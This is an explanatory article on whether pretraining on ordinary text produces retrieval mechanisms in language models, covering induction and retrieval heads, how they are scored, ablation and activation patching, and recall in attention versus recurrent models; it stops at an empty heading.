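# Whether pretraining on ordinary text produces retrieval mechanisms in language models

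## What is a retrieval mechanism in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a text. A retrieval mechanism is a part of the network that finds something stated earlier in the text, such as a name or a definition, and uses it to help predict the next word. Engineers do not usually design these mechanisms. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, and researchers find components that perform lookups when they examine the trained network. One explanation is that ordinary writing contains many words that are hard to predict without referring to earlier ones, so a network trained on enough of it may learn to look them up.

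Most of the training happens during pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, with no labelled task. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Chat assistants go through further training, called fine-tuning.

A retrieval demand is a place in a text where looking up something earlier makes the next token easier to predict. For example, a lease might name the tenant on its first page and end nine pages later with the same name printed under a signature line. A model can easily predict the name at the end if it can look it up on the first page, but otherwise it has to guess.

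Finding the tenant's name is in-context retrieval, because the answer is in the text the model is reading. A model can also recall facts from its weights. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model must have stored the fact in its parameters during training. In both cases the output is just a likely next token, so the two look alike from outside.

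Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, describe in-context retrieval as a request applied to a context. They write the request like a database query, such as one that selects the name whose role is "city" from a story set in Valencia. They built 15 sets of prompts on this pattern. One asks about characters in a story, another has the model continue a French translation with a surname from the English original, and a third asks for the Python variable whose type fits a function. Some of the questions, such as which continent Muhammad Ali lived on, fit the same template but test recall from the weights, because the prompt does not contain the answer.

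### How a transformer moves information between words

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. Given tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a transformer computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\mathrm{softmax}(\pi_n)$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the list of logits at position $n$. Pretraining lowers the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The objective has no term for looking back at earlier tokens, so a lookup reduces the loss only where it raises the probability of the right token.

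Between input and output, each position in the text carries a vector, the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token at that position, and every layer adds to it:

$$z_k^{l}=z_k^{l-1}+a_k^{l}+m_k^{l}$$

The term $a_k^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_k^l$ from a small feed-forward network, the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. The MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers looking for in-context retrieval have concentrated on attention heads.

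A head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$, called the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_j=W_Kx_j,\qquad v_j=W_Vx_j$$

It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The better the match, the larger the attention weight $A_{ij}$. The head then adds up the values in proportion to those weights and writes the result into the stream at position $i$:

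$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j),\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j$$

In practice, models also rescale the query-key products before the softmax. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, and the best-understood retrieval mechanism depends on that separation.

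### The induction circuit, step by step

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The induction circuit completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces this circuit on the sequence "a b c a b", where the pattern suggests c comes next.

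The mechanism begins with a previous-token head in an early layer. At every position, this head attends to the previous position, regardless of the tokens, and writes the identity of the token there into the current position's residual stream. The residual streams then contain the following:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match for the final b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | no |
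| 2 | b | preceded by a | no |
| 3 | c | preceded by b | yes |
| 4 | a | preceded by c | no |
| 5 | b | preceded by a | no |

In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, b, and its keys from the marks in the third column. Only position 3 carries the mark "preceded by b", so nearly all the attention goes there. The head then copies the identity of position 3's own token, c, to position 5. This raises the logit for c, and the model predicts c.

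Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys are shifted one token back, so each position's key encodes the preceding token. When the current token is b, the head therefore attends to the token after an earlier b, which is the token it should predict. Without the shift, the head would attend to the earlier b itself and copy it.

A single head cannot do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that an attention score depends only on what the two positions' streams contain. Before any other head has acted, the stream at c contains no information about the b before it, so an earlier head has to put it there. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but none in models with one. The one-layer models had to rely on cruder statistics of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then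 C is more likely".

The circuit works on names, code, and strings of random tokens that never appeared in the training text, because none of its steps depends on what the tokens mean.

### Two scores for finding the heads

That indifference to meaning gives researchers a clean test. They draw a random sequence of $n$ tokens, feed it to the model twice in a row, and measure how much attention a head pays, from each token in the repeat, to the token that followed its first occurrence. The average is the prefix-matching score. In the form that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use, lightly rewritten, it is

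$$\mathrm{PS}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha^{(h)}(i,\;i-n+1)$$

where $\alpha^{(h)}(i,j)$ is the attention of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$. Take "a b c a b c", with $n=3$. A perfect induction head attends from the second a to the first b, from the second b to the first c, and from the second c to the second a. If the three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7. Since the tokens are random, knowledge stored in the weights about which words go together gives no help.

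Fittschen and colleagues use sequences of 128 tokens, on which a head that spread its attention blindly would score about 0.008, and count a head as an induction head above 0.3. The cut-off is a convention. The score also covers only half of what Olsson and colleagues require of an induction head, which must both attend to the right token and raise that token's logit. Aoyama and colleagues measured the two properties separately and found them highly correlated, so most studies report attention alone. (One appendix in Olsson and colleagues words the score as attention to tokens that came before the earlier match. That conflicts with their own definition, and the formula above follows the definition.)

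Retrieval heads are the target of a different score, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced. It rests on the needle-in-a-haystack test: the experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most lies inside the needle and holds the very token the model is producing. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense,

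$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over roughly 600 tests per model, varying the length of the haystack and the depth of the needle, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) kept this threshold for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3.

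The retrieval score rewards only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can therefore miss heads that find a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases or reasons from. The score can also credit heads that did not initially locate the needle. Once the model has written the needle's first few words, a plain induction head can supply many of the rest by attending to where the latest word appears in the needle and copying the word after it. The formula does not distinguish a head that located the needle from one that only continued the copying, so a high retrieval score is weaker evidence of search than its name suggests.

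### What ablation and patching can prove

Both scores describe what a head does. To test whether the model's output causally depends on the head, researchers intervene on the network.

In an ablation, researchers disable a component of a model and measure the effect. Ma and Okazaki, for example, zero each retrieval head's part of the output matrix, so that the head contributes nothing to later layers. They compare the result with masking the same number of randomly chosen heads, a necessary control because removing any fifty heads may do some damage. Fittschen and colleagues used ablation to check the two-step account of induction in a model of 127 million parameters. When they zeroed the model's two previous-token heads, in layers 1 and 4, the prefix-matching score of an induction head in layer 5 fell from 0.70 to 0.01. This strongly suggests that the later head uses the output of the earlier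 heads.

The size of an ablation effect can still mislead. Zeroing a component that never outputs zero gives later parts of the network unusual input, and they may fail for that reason alone. In the same model, zeroing the output of the first layer's MLP almost completely silenced a previous-token head and an induction head. Both heads kept working when Fittschen and colleagues instead replaced that output with its average, which is the same at every position. The heads needed a fixed signal from the MLP, but nothing specific to the text.

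An ablation that changes nothing can be just as misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. They cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation made the original head look less than a third as important as it was.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies an internal state from one run into the other. To test the induction circuit, for example, the clean input could be "a b c a b" and the corrupted input "a d c a b". In the corrupted run, c is marked "preceded by d", so the final b has no match and the model should fail to predict c. The experimenter then copies the previous-token head's output at c from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the account above is right,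 c is now marked "preceded by b" and the model predicts c again. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching in this direction denoising, and it tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts the corrupted state into the clean run and tests whether the clean state was necessary.

A component can pass either the noising or the denoising test and fail the other. If an output needs two components at once, restoring only one has no effect, so denoising misses both. Noising misses both when either component would be enough, because breaking one leaves the other to produce the output. Backup heads create this second situation in real models.

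A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it. Variengien and Winsor found that no single set of components in Pythia-2.8b, a base model, retrieved the city from a story on every input. Some attention heads did so only when the city had a particular name, and one of these heads responded to "Cusco". An experimenter who tested only stories about Cusco would have mistaken that head for one that retrieves any city.

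In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) also raise a problem with combining results from separate heads. Suppose patching one head widens the right answer's lead over a competitor by half a logit. Anyone who reuses that number in a circuit diagram assumes that the head would contribute as much after an earlier head had changed, and patching one head at a time generally cannot test that assumption. Kadu and colleagues tested it directly on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which works out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The assumption roughly held in that circuit, though they treat the result as exploratory.

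A single intervention establishes little about a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, sets a reasonable standard: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Even meeting this standard doesn't explain why training produced the circuit, because ablation and patching are applied to a network that has already been trained.

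### Three claims in one sentence

"Pretraining produces retrieval mechanisms" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The claim that pretraining produces retrieval mechanisms can be read in three ways. The weakest reading, presence, is that a base model contains such circuits. Researchers can check this by scoring the attention heads of a model that has only been pretrained. A stronger reading, cause, is that the retrieval demands in the text made the circuits form, so an otherwise identical model trained on text without those demands would lack them. Testing this requires changing the training text and training again. The third reading, dependence, is that the model's behaviour relies on the circuits, so disabling them makes it worse at something it could do before. The interventions described in the previous section can test this.

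Finding a retrieval mechanism in a trained model does not show that pretraining produced it. Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit by hand into a network with otherwise random weights. They used measurements from a trained model as a guide but copied none of its weights. Before training, the network's four induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.74 and 0.81. When they trained it on English, its induction heads formed in the places they had chosen. A researcher who examined only the finished model would find induction heads and might well conclude, wrongly, that the English text had produced them.

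Showing that training text causes a mechanism to form also doesn't show that a given behaviour depends on it. For example, repeated phrases in the text might give rise to induction heads, but few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, might not depend on those heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a broader notion that they measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Their evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. Aoyama and colleagues cite a later finding by Yin and Steinhardt that few-shot learning relies instead on a different set, called function vector heads. If that is right, removing the induction heads would leave few-shot learning largely intact, even if the training text caused them to form. Whether a model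 depends on a head varies with the behaviour, so a head that is essential for repeating a serial number may be irrelevant to sorting film reviews.

### The variety hypothesis and its rivals

Natural text involves many kinds of lookup, such as finding a pronoun's antecedent, the value assigned to a variable in a program, or a name in the original of a translated sentence. The variety hypothesis is a more ambitious version of the causal claim. It holds that a model trained on many kinds of lookup would acquire retrieval mechanisms that are more general, or more numerous, than those of a model trained on equally many lookups of a single kind. The comparison has to hold the number of lookups fixed because varied text may contain more of them.

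Aoyama and colleagues argue instead that repetition is enough to form induction heads, even without variety. On this view, the heads form if pairs of adjacent tokens recur often within a text and the first token of a pair reliably predicts the second. The lease and the Python program would then contribute in the same way, by containing repeated pairs. The two views could each be right about different mechanisms. An induction head exploits exact repetition, but finding the city in a story to answer a question involves no repeated pair of tokens. An account based on repetition would have to explain how a model gets from copying repeated pairs to answering such questions.

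Another rival explanation is that retrieval comes mostly from the architecture. Attention compares one position with all the earlier ones by content, which is already close to a lookup, so training may need to add only a little. Architecture does set limits. Aoyama and colleagues cite results that a transformer needs at least two attention layers for the induction task unless its internal vectors become exponentially larger. But their own two-layer model formed no induction heads when it was trained on text in windows of 16 tokens or fewer, where few repeated pairs can fit.

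Fittschen and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture on English and, separately, on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. The model trained on English developed induction heads, while the one trained on Shuffle-Dyck did not, so the architecture cannot have been sufficient to produce them. Shuffle-Dyck does require a model to keep track of earlier tokens, since a closing bracket is legal only if one of its type is still open. Needing to use earlier tokens was therefore evidently not enough either, and what the text requires the model to find in those tokens must also matter.

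## How often does ordinary text call for a lookup?

Ordinary text contains several kinds of lookup, and some are much easier to count than others. The easiest is a repeated name or phrase. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the examples of "the Dursleys" in Harry Potter and "public static void" in Java code. A program can find these by searching for pairs of adjacent tokens that occur twice. Most other kinds leave little or no such trace:

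| Kind | Example | What the model has to find | Does a token pair repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name or phrase | "the Dursleys", a page after the first mention | The earlier mention | Yes |
| Variable in code | "return total_cost", after a line that defines total_cost | The variable's name | Only inside the name |
| List entry | A recipe lists "50 g butter", and step 2 is "melt the butter" | The ingredient | No |
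| Reference to a person | A report introduces Mrs Patel, the surgeon, and continues "The surgeon said she" | The title "Mrs" | No |
| Answer to a question | A passage dates a bridge to 1932, and a quiz below it asks for the year | The date | No |
| Chain of lookups | A passage about llamas | Two linked facts | No |

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, takes the llama passage from Wikipedia. According to the article, llamas live together as a herd, and a cria is a baby llama, alpaca, vicuña or guanaco. A later sentence describes crias being born with all the females of the herd gathering around. To predict "herd" there, rather than "flock" or "pack", a model would first have to find that crias are llamas and then that llamas live in herds. Muşat writes a chain of $D$ lookups as

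$$\dots x_{D-1}x_D\dots x_1x_2\dots x_0x_1\dots x_0\;\rightarrow\;x_D$$

With $D=1$, this is the pattern an induction head completes. The llama passage has $D=2$. A program that sets a = 3, b = a and c = b, then prints c, has $D=3$.

The program is the clearer example of text that calls for a lookup, because a model could not guess the value of c without following the assignments. A model could guess "herd" just because the word has already appeared in the article and fits the sentence, or because it learned about llamas in pretraining.

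### What one lookup is worth

Suppose a news article has already mentioned a surname, and a model that ignored the earlier mention would give the surname a probability of 0.001 where it next appears. If copying raises this to 0.8, the loss on that token falls by

$$-\ln 0.001-(-\ln 0.8)=\ln 800\approx 6.7\ \text{nats}$$

If a model made this saving on one token in a hundred, its average loss would fall by 0.067 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The saving is much smaller for common phrases. After "of", a model might already give "the" a probability of 0.3, and raising that to 0.4 saves 0.29 nats.

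Copying also raises the loss when it is wrong. If the model gives the surname a probability of 0.8 and another word follows, that word has only about a fifth of the probability it would otherwise have had, which adds 1.6 nats to the loss. Copying this confidently therefore lowers the average loss only if the surname follows at least about one time in five.

Names tend to recur within a text. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, split Associated Press articles in half and measured how often a word from the first half appeared again in the second. Of the 1,143 articles from 1990 that had "hostages" in the first half, 638 (56%) also had it in the second, compared with only 0.7% of articles that didn't have it in the first half.

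Church found that the surname Noriega appeared in about 0.6% of articles, but an article that mentioned Noriega once had about a 75% chance of mentioning him again. If mentions were independent, that chance would have been about 0.6%. Ordinary first names recurred 11% to 18% of the time. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common, but in 1990 "Kennedy" recurred 27% of the time and "except" 5%.

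Once a word had appeared in an article, its chance of returning hardly depended on how common it was. A model is unlikely to predict a rare word from general knowledge of the language, so copying helps most with rare words, and these are often no less likely to return than common ones. However, Church's figures measure whether a word returns anywhere in the rest of an article, not the chance that it comes next at any particular point.

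### Counting repeated pairs

Şahin and colleagues applied an exact-match rule to the training text of a model with one billion parameters. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and papers. Under their rule, token $x_j$ counts as predictable by induction if the pair it completes has already occurred in the context:

$$(x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\quad\text{for some } i<j$$

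This covered 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens, or 31.7%. They also tried a looser rule that matches two pairs if their corresponding tokens have similar embeddings, the numerical codes the model uses to represent them. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84. The looser rule required a similarity of at least 0.3 and covered 21.8 billion tokens, or 52.5%.

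Şahin and colleagues infer from the 31.7% that copying is useful at a substantial fraction of positions. But the model may not need to copy at every position where copying would give the right answer. For example, "of the" probably occurs many times in a long article, and every occurrence after the first counts toward the 31.7%, even though a model can predict "the" after "of" fairly well without looking back.

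The rule also relies on already knowing the next word. A page might contain "the" forty times, followed by thirty different words. The rule counts the next word as predictable if it is any of those thirty, but a model that looked up earlier instances of "the" would have no clear reason to choose one over the others. The looser rule also matches tokens that are only vaguely alike, so it probably overstates the need for lookup even more.

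Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) made a stricter count in *Zoology*, a study of how well different architectures perform associative recall, which means using one item to find another that appeared with it earlier in the text. In one of their examples, a text mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim" again, and the model should recall "Rice". They too looked for repeated pairs in the Pile, but excluded any that had occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorised them. This left 6.4% of tokens.

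That is about a fifth of the share that Şahin and colleagues found. The two set-ups are not identical, but the frequency limit probably accounts for most of the difference. The 6.4% is only an estimate of the need for lookups. It includes the later pieces of some rare words that a model could complete from memory. It leaves out common pairs, even where looking back would help, and everything in the table above that involves no repeated pair. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that models often have to match looser patterns, such as synonyms.

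### What happens to models that are bad at lookups

Arora and colleagues arrived at the 6.4% figure while trying to explain why some newer architectures predicted text less well than transformers. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. The newer models replaced attention with gated convolutions, which need less computation and mix information from earlier positions using filters that stay the same for every text. One of these models, RWKV, is usually described as a recurrent network, a type of model that updates a fixed-size memory as it processes a text.

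They trained 17 models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same data. The table gives the perplexities of four of them, each with about 360 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens (6.4%) | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
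| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV did slightly better than attention on the other tokens and much worse on the recall tokens, where its loss was higher by $\ln(3.82/1.98)\approx 0.66$ nats. Recall tokens are 6.4% of all tokens, so this adds $0.064\times 0.66\approx 0.042$ nats to RWKV's average loss, which is more than the whole gap between the two models, $\ln(9.79/9.44)\approx 0.036$. Arora and colleagues attribute an average of 82% of the gap between attention and the gated convolutions to recall tokens. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted these tokens less well than an attention model with 70 million.

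They then tested whether lookups were what the weaker models lacked. They took a simple gated-convolution model with a perplexity of 11.01 and added three attention layers that acted only on tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell to 9.54, close to the attention model's 9.44. When the added attention acted on randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from extra attention in general.

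The result puzzled Arora and colleagues at first because gated convolutions had already passed artificial tests of recall. Each of those tests had one question, always at the end of a list. Real text can require many lookups, at different places and over different distances. They therefore designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then has to give the numbers for several letters in turn. Two-layer attention models solved it with internal vectors of 64 numbers, whatever the length of the sequence, while the gated convolutions needed vectors about as long as the sequence.

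Later work has narrowed the gap. The same group trained newer models in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024). One was Mamba, a recurrent model that can adjust what it keeps in memory according to the text. At about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba had a perplexity of 1.96 on recall tokens and 7.48 overall, compared with 1.74 and 7.26 for a transformer. If recall tokens again made up 6.4% of the text, they account for only about a quarter of the overall gap. The 82% figure therefore applies to the architectures of 2023 and is not a general measure of how much retrieval contributes to predicting text.

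Models with only a small difference in loss can still differ greatly in ability. On FDA, a test of extracting information from documents, the transformer scored 73% and Mamba 13%. The group also proved that any recurrent model needs memory proportional to the text's length to solve multi-query recall exactly. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) introduced Mamba-2, which did much better than Mamba on multi-query recall even with the same memory size, so memory size is not the only factor in practice.

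Part of the recurrent models' original weakness at recall came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that these models learned artificial recall only within a narrow range of learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights). The *Zoology* experiments used four learning rates per architecture and could have missed that range. With finer tuning, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its internal vectors, though Hyena still trailed attention when its vectors were short. This weakens the claim that such models cannot perform recall, but it doesn't change the count of recall tokens in the Pile.

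### How far back the answer lies

Most predictions depend mainly on nearby text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models more and more of the preceding text until they predicted the next token correctly and confidently. In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. This figure covers only easier tokens, because they excluded those the models could not predict even with the full text. A lookup can also reach back far fewer than 96 tokens, as when a sentence repeats a name from the previous one.

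Books contain many longer gaps. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) sampled 220,000 tokens from books and found that about 22,000 had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier. The model they studied predicted these tokens better when given more of the preceding text, up to about 8,000 tokens. It could also go slightly beyond copying, as when it predicted the heading "Chapter V" in one novel from a "Chapter IV" 2,300 tokens earlier. When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10.

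Not every token that benefits from distant text calls for a lookup. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) doubled the text available to the model Yi from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Its predictions improved on 52.6% of tokens but got worse on 43.7%, so many of the improvements may be noise. Nouns, adjectives and the first tokens of words gained the most on average. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a stricter definition from earlier work, in which a "key token" must become clearly easier to predict with the full text, and the model must then predict it reasonably well. This is closer to the definition of a retrieval demand than any count of repeated pairs.

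Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, searched for a broader pattern, which they call a parallel structure. This is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, the researchers trained GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much this raised the log probability of a later phrase's final token. For their training experiments, they treated the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of pairs as parallel structures. They chose these percentages themselves, so the percentages don't measure how common the structures are.

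The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, with a median of 292. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that parallel structures span long distances. However, they searched windows of 1,024 tokens, and two positions picked at random from a window of that size are about 341 tokens apart on average, with a median of 300. The distances could therefore mostly reflect the size of the window.

The kinds of structure they found are more informative. They include exact repetitions, synonyms, recurring layouts, grammatical patterns such as a pronoun followed by a verb, and pairs that depend on knowledge, such as a basketball player followed by his position. Many of these are not lookups in the sense of finding a particular item. The phrase ending in 2015 can help a model predict that a year comes next, but it doesn't contain the answer, 2013.

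## Which retrieval mechanisms have been found in models trained on text?

The induction circuit completes pairs of tokens that have already occurred, but many lookups in ordinary text involve no repeated pair. Researchers have found other mechanisms for some of these lookups. The one they have mapped in most detail chooses a name in one type of sentence, while others respond to almost any question whose answer is in the prompt.

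### Choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a base model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be Mary, since John is the one giving. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80%, presumably because words other than the two names sometimes get the highest probability.

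The circuit reaches its answer by elimination:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where the name appeared before. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass this record on to later heads, as part of their queries.
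3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads have turned them away from "John", so most of their attention goes to "Mary".

The name movers generally copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three would output if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention, and this step is specific to this kind of sentence. When the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' signal with one from a sentence about three unrelated people, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

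The steering signal depends more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. Replacing the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the S-inhibition heads' output. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. The induction heads in this circuit therefore point to an earlier place in the text, a different role from the one they have when predicting the next token of a repeated sequence. A high prefix-matching score identifies an induction head but doesn't show everything the model uses it for.

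If the circuit works by eliminating repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that Mary, the correct answer, had a good day, so that both names occurred twice. The model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John.

The map is incomplete. Its 26 heads alone preserve 87% of the model's preference for the right name. However, the researchers searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and for some groups the difference was nearly as large as the original preference. Removing all three name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name. The study therefore shows that pretraining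 can produce a multi-step retrieval circuit, but not that other models use the same one.

### One prompt's question, another prompt's story

Variengien and Winsor looked for structure common to many models and tasks. They built ORION, a collection of 15 sets of prompts covering six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, abstract pattern matching and code. They ran these prompts on 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

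They wrote the requests as database queries and designed each task so that any request can be applied to any context and has a known answer. This makes it possible to combine the request from one prompt with the context from another. Suppose prompt 1 tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, and prompt 2 tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The experimenters run the model on prompt 2, but at layer $L$ they replace the residual stream at the last position with the one from prompt 1:

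$$z_n^{L}(\text{prompt 2})\leftarrow z_n^{L}(\text{prompt 1})$$

The later layers can still read the whole of Bob's story at the earlier positions. What the model answers depends on the layer, as the results for Pythia-2.8b show:

| Where the replacement happens | Answer | What the replaced state contained |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | Nothing that changes the answer |
| Layers 15 and 16 | Paris | The request for a city |
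| After layer 27 | Valencia | The answer to prompt 1 |

"Paris" is not the answer to either prompt, so the model can produce it only if the middle layers hold the request in a form that the later layers can apply to a different story. In Pythia-2.8b, the patched model found these combined answers as accurately as it normally answered questions. The method also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the state must represent what the question asks for, not just its wording or position.

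In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the model gave the correct token for the combined prompt at least 70% of the probability it normally gave to correct answers. This is strong evidence that the division into stages is common, but Variengien and Winsor used the best layer for each combination and left out combinations in which the model's normal accuracy was 70% or lower. The result therefore describes how models do tasks they can already do well. The main exception was the abstract pattern-matching task, where the large models did not show the effect. When the effect did appear on that task, it was usually strongest at earlier layers, perhaps because a request that is just a string to match takes little processing.

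The shared structure is a division between layers and doesn't require a shared set of heads. Many specialised heads, like the city-specific ones in Pythia-2.8b, may carry out the lookup in the later layers, with different heads contributing on different inputs.

### Heads that copy from anywhere in the text

A model with such specialists may also have heads that contribute to nearly every lookup. Wu and colleagues searched for these heads in models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, using their needle-in-a-haystack score. Only about 3% to 6% of heads exceeded their threshold of 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Of the heads that passed, 12 in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K copied at least one token of the needle in every test.

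When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. In one example, the needle was that the best way to enjoy San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, it wrote a fluent but wrong answer, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge.

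They also masked these heads in an instruction-tuned Mistral model, which made it worse at answering questions about recent news articles. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, masking made little difference when the model answered immediately, but lowered its scores when it reasoned step by step, which involves going back to details in the question. This fits the distinction between retrieving information from the text and recalling it from the weights.

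The clearest masking result comes from *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026). Bayram tested whether OLMo-2-7B could find passphrases of five random characters hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of text. Masking the 87 heads Bayram had identified as retrieval heads reduced the model's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 randomly chosen other heads left it at 1.00.

The same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B reduced accuracy only to 0.58. Either other heads could substitute for the disabled ones or the detection method had missed some of the important heads. Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the 87 heads locate the passphrase. A model cannot produce five random characters without copying them, so disabling the heads that copy the passphrase would cause a total failure even if the model could still locate it.

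Random heads are not always dispensable either. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked heads in Llama-3.1-8B on harder tests, in which the model answered questions about 32,000-token texts. They drew the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Heads masked | Score with retrieval heads masked | Median score with random heads masked |
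|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 48.2 |

The retrieval heads still mattered far more than the others, but removing 64 random heads lowered the model's score by more than a third. Bayram's perfect control result may be partly because the passphrase test was easy.

### Do the heads come from pretraining?

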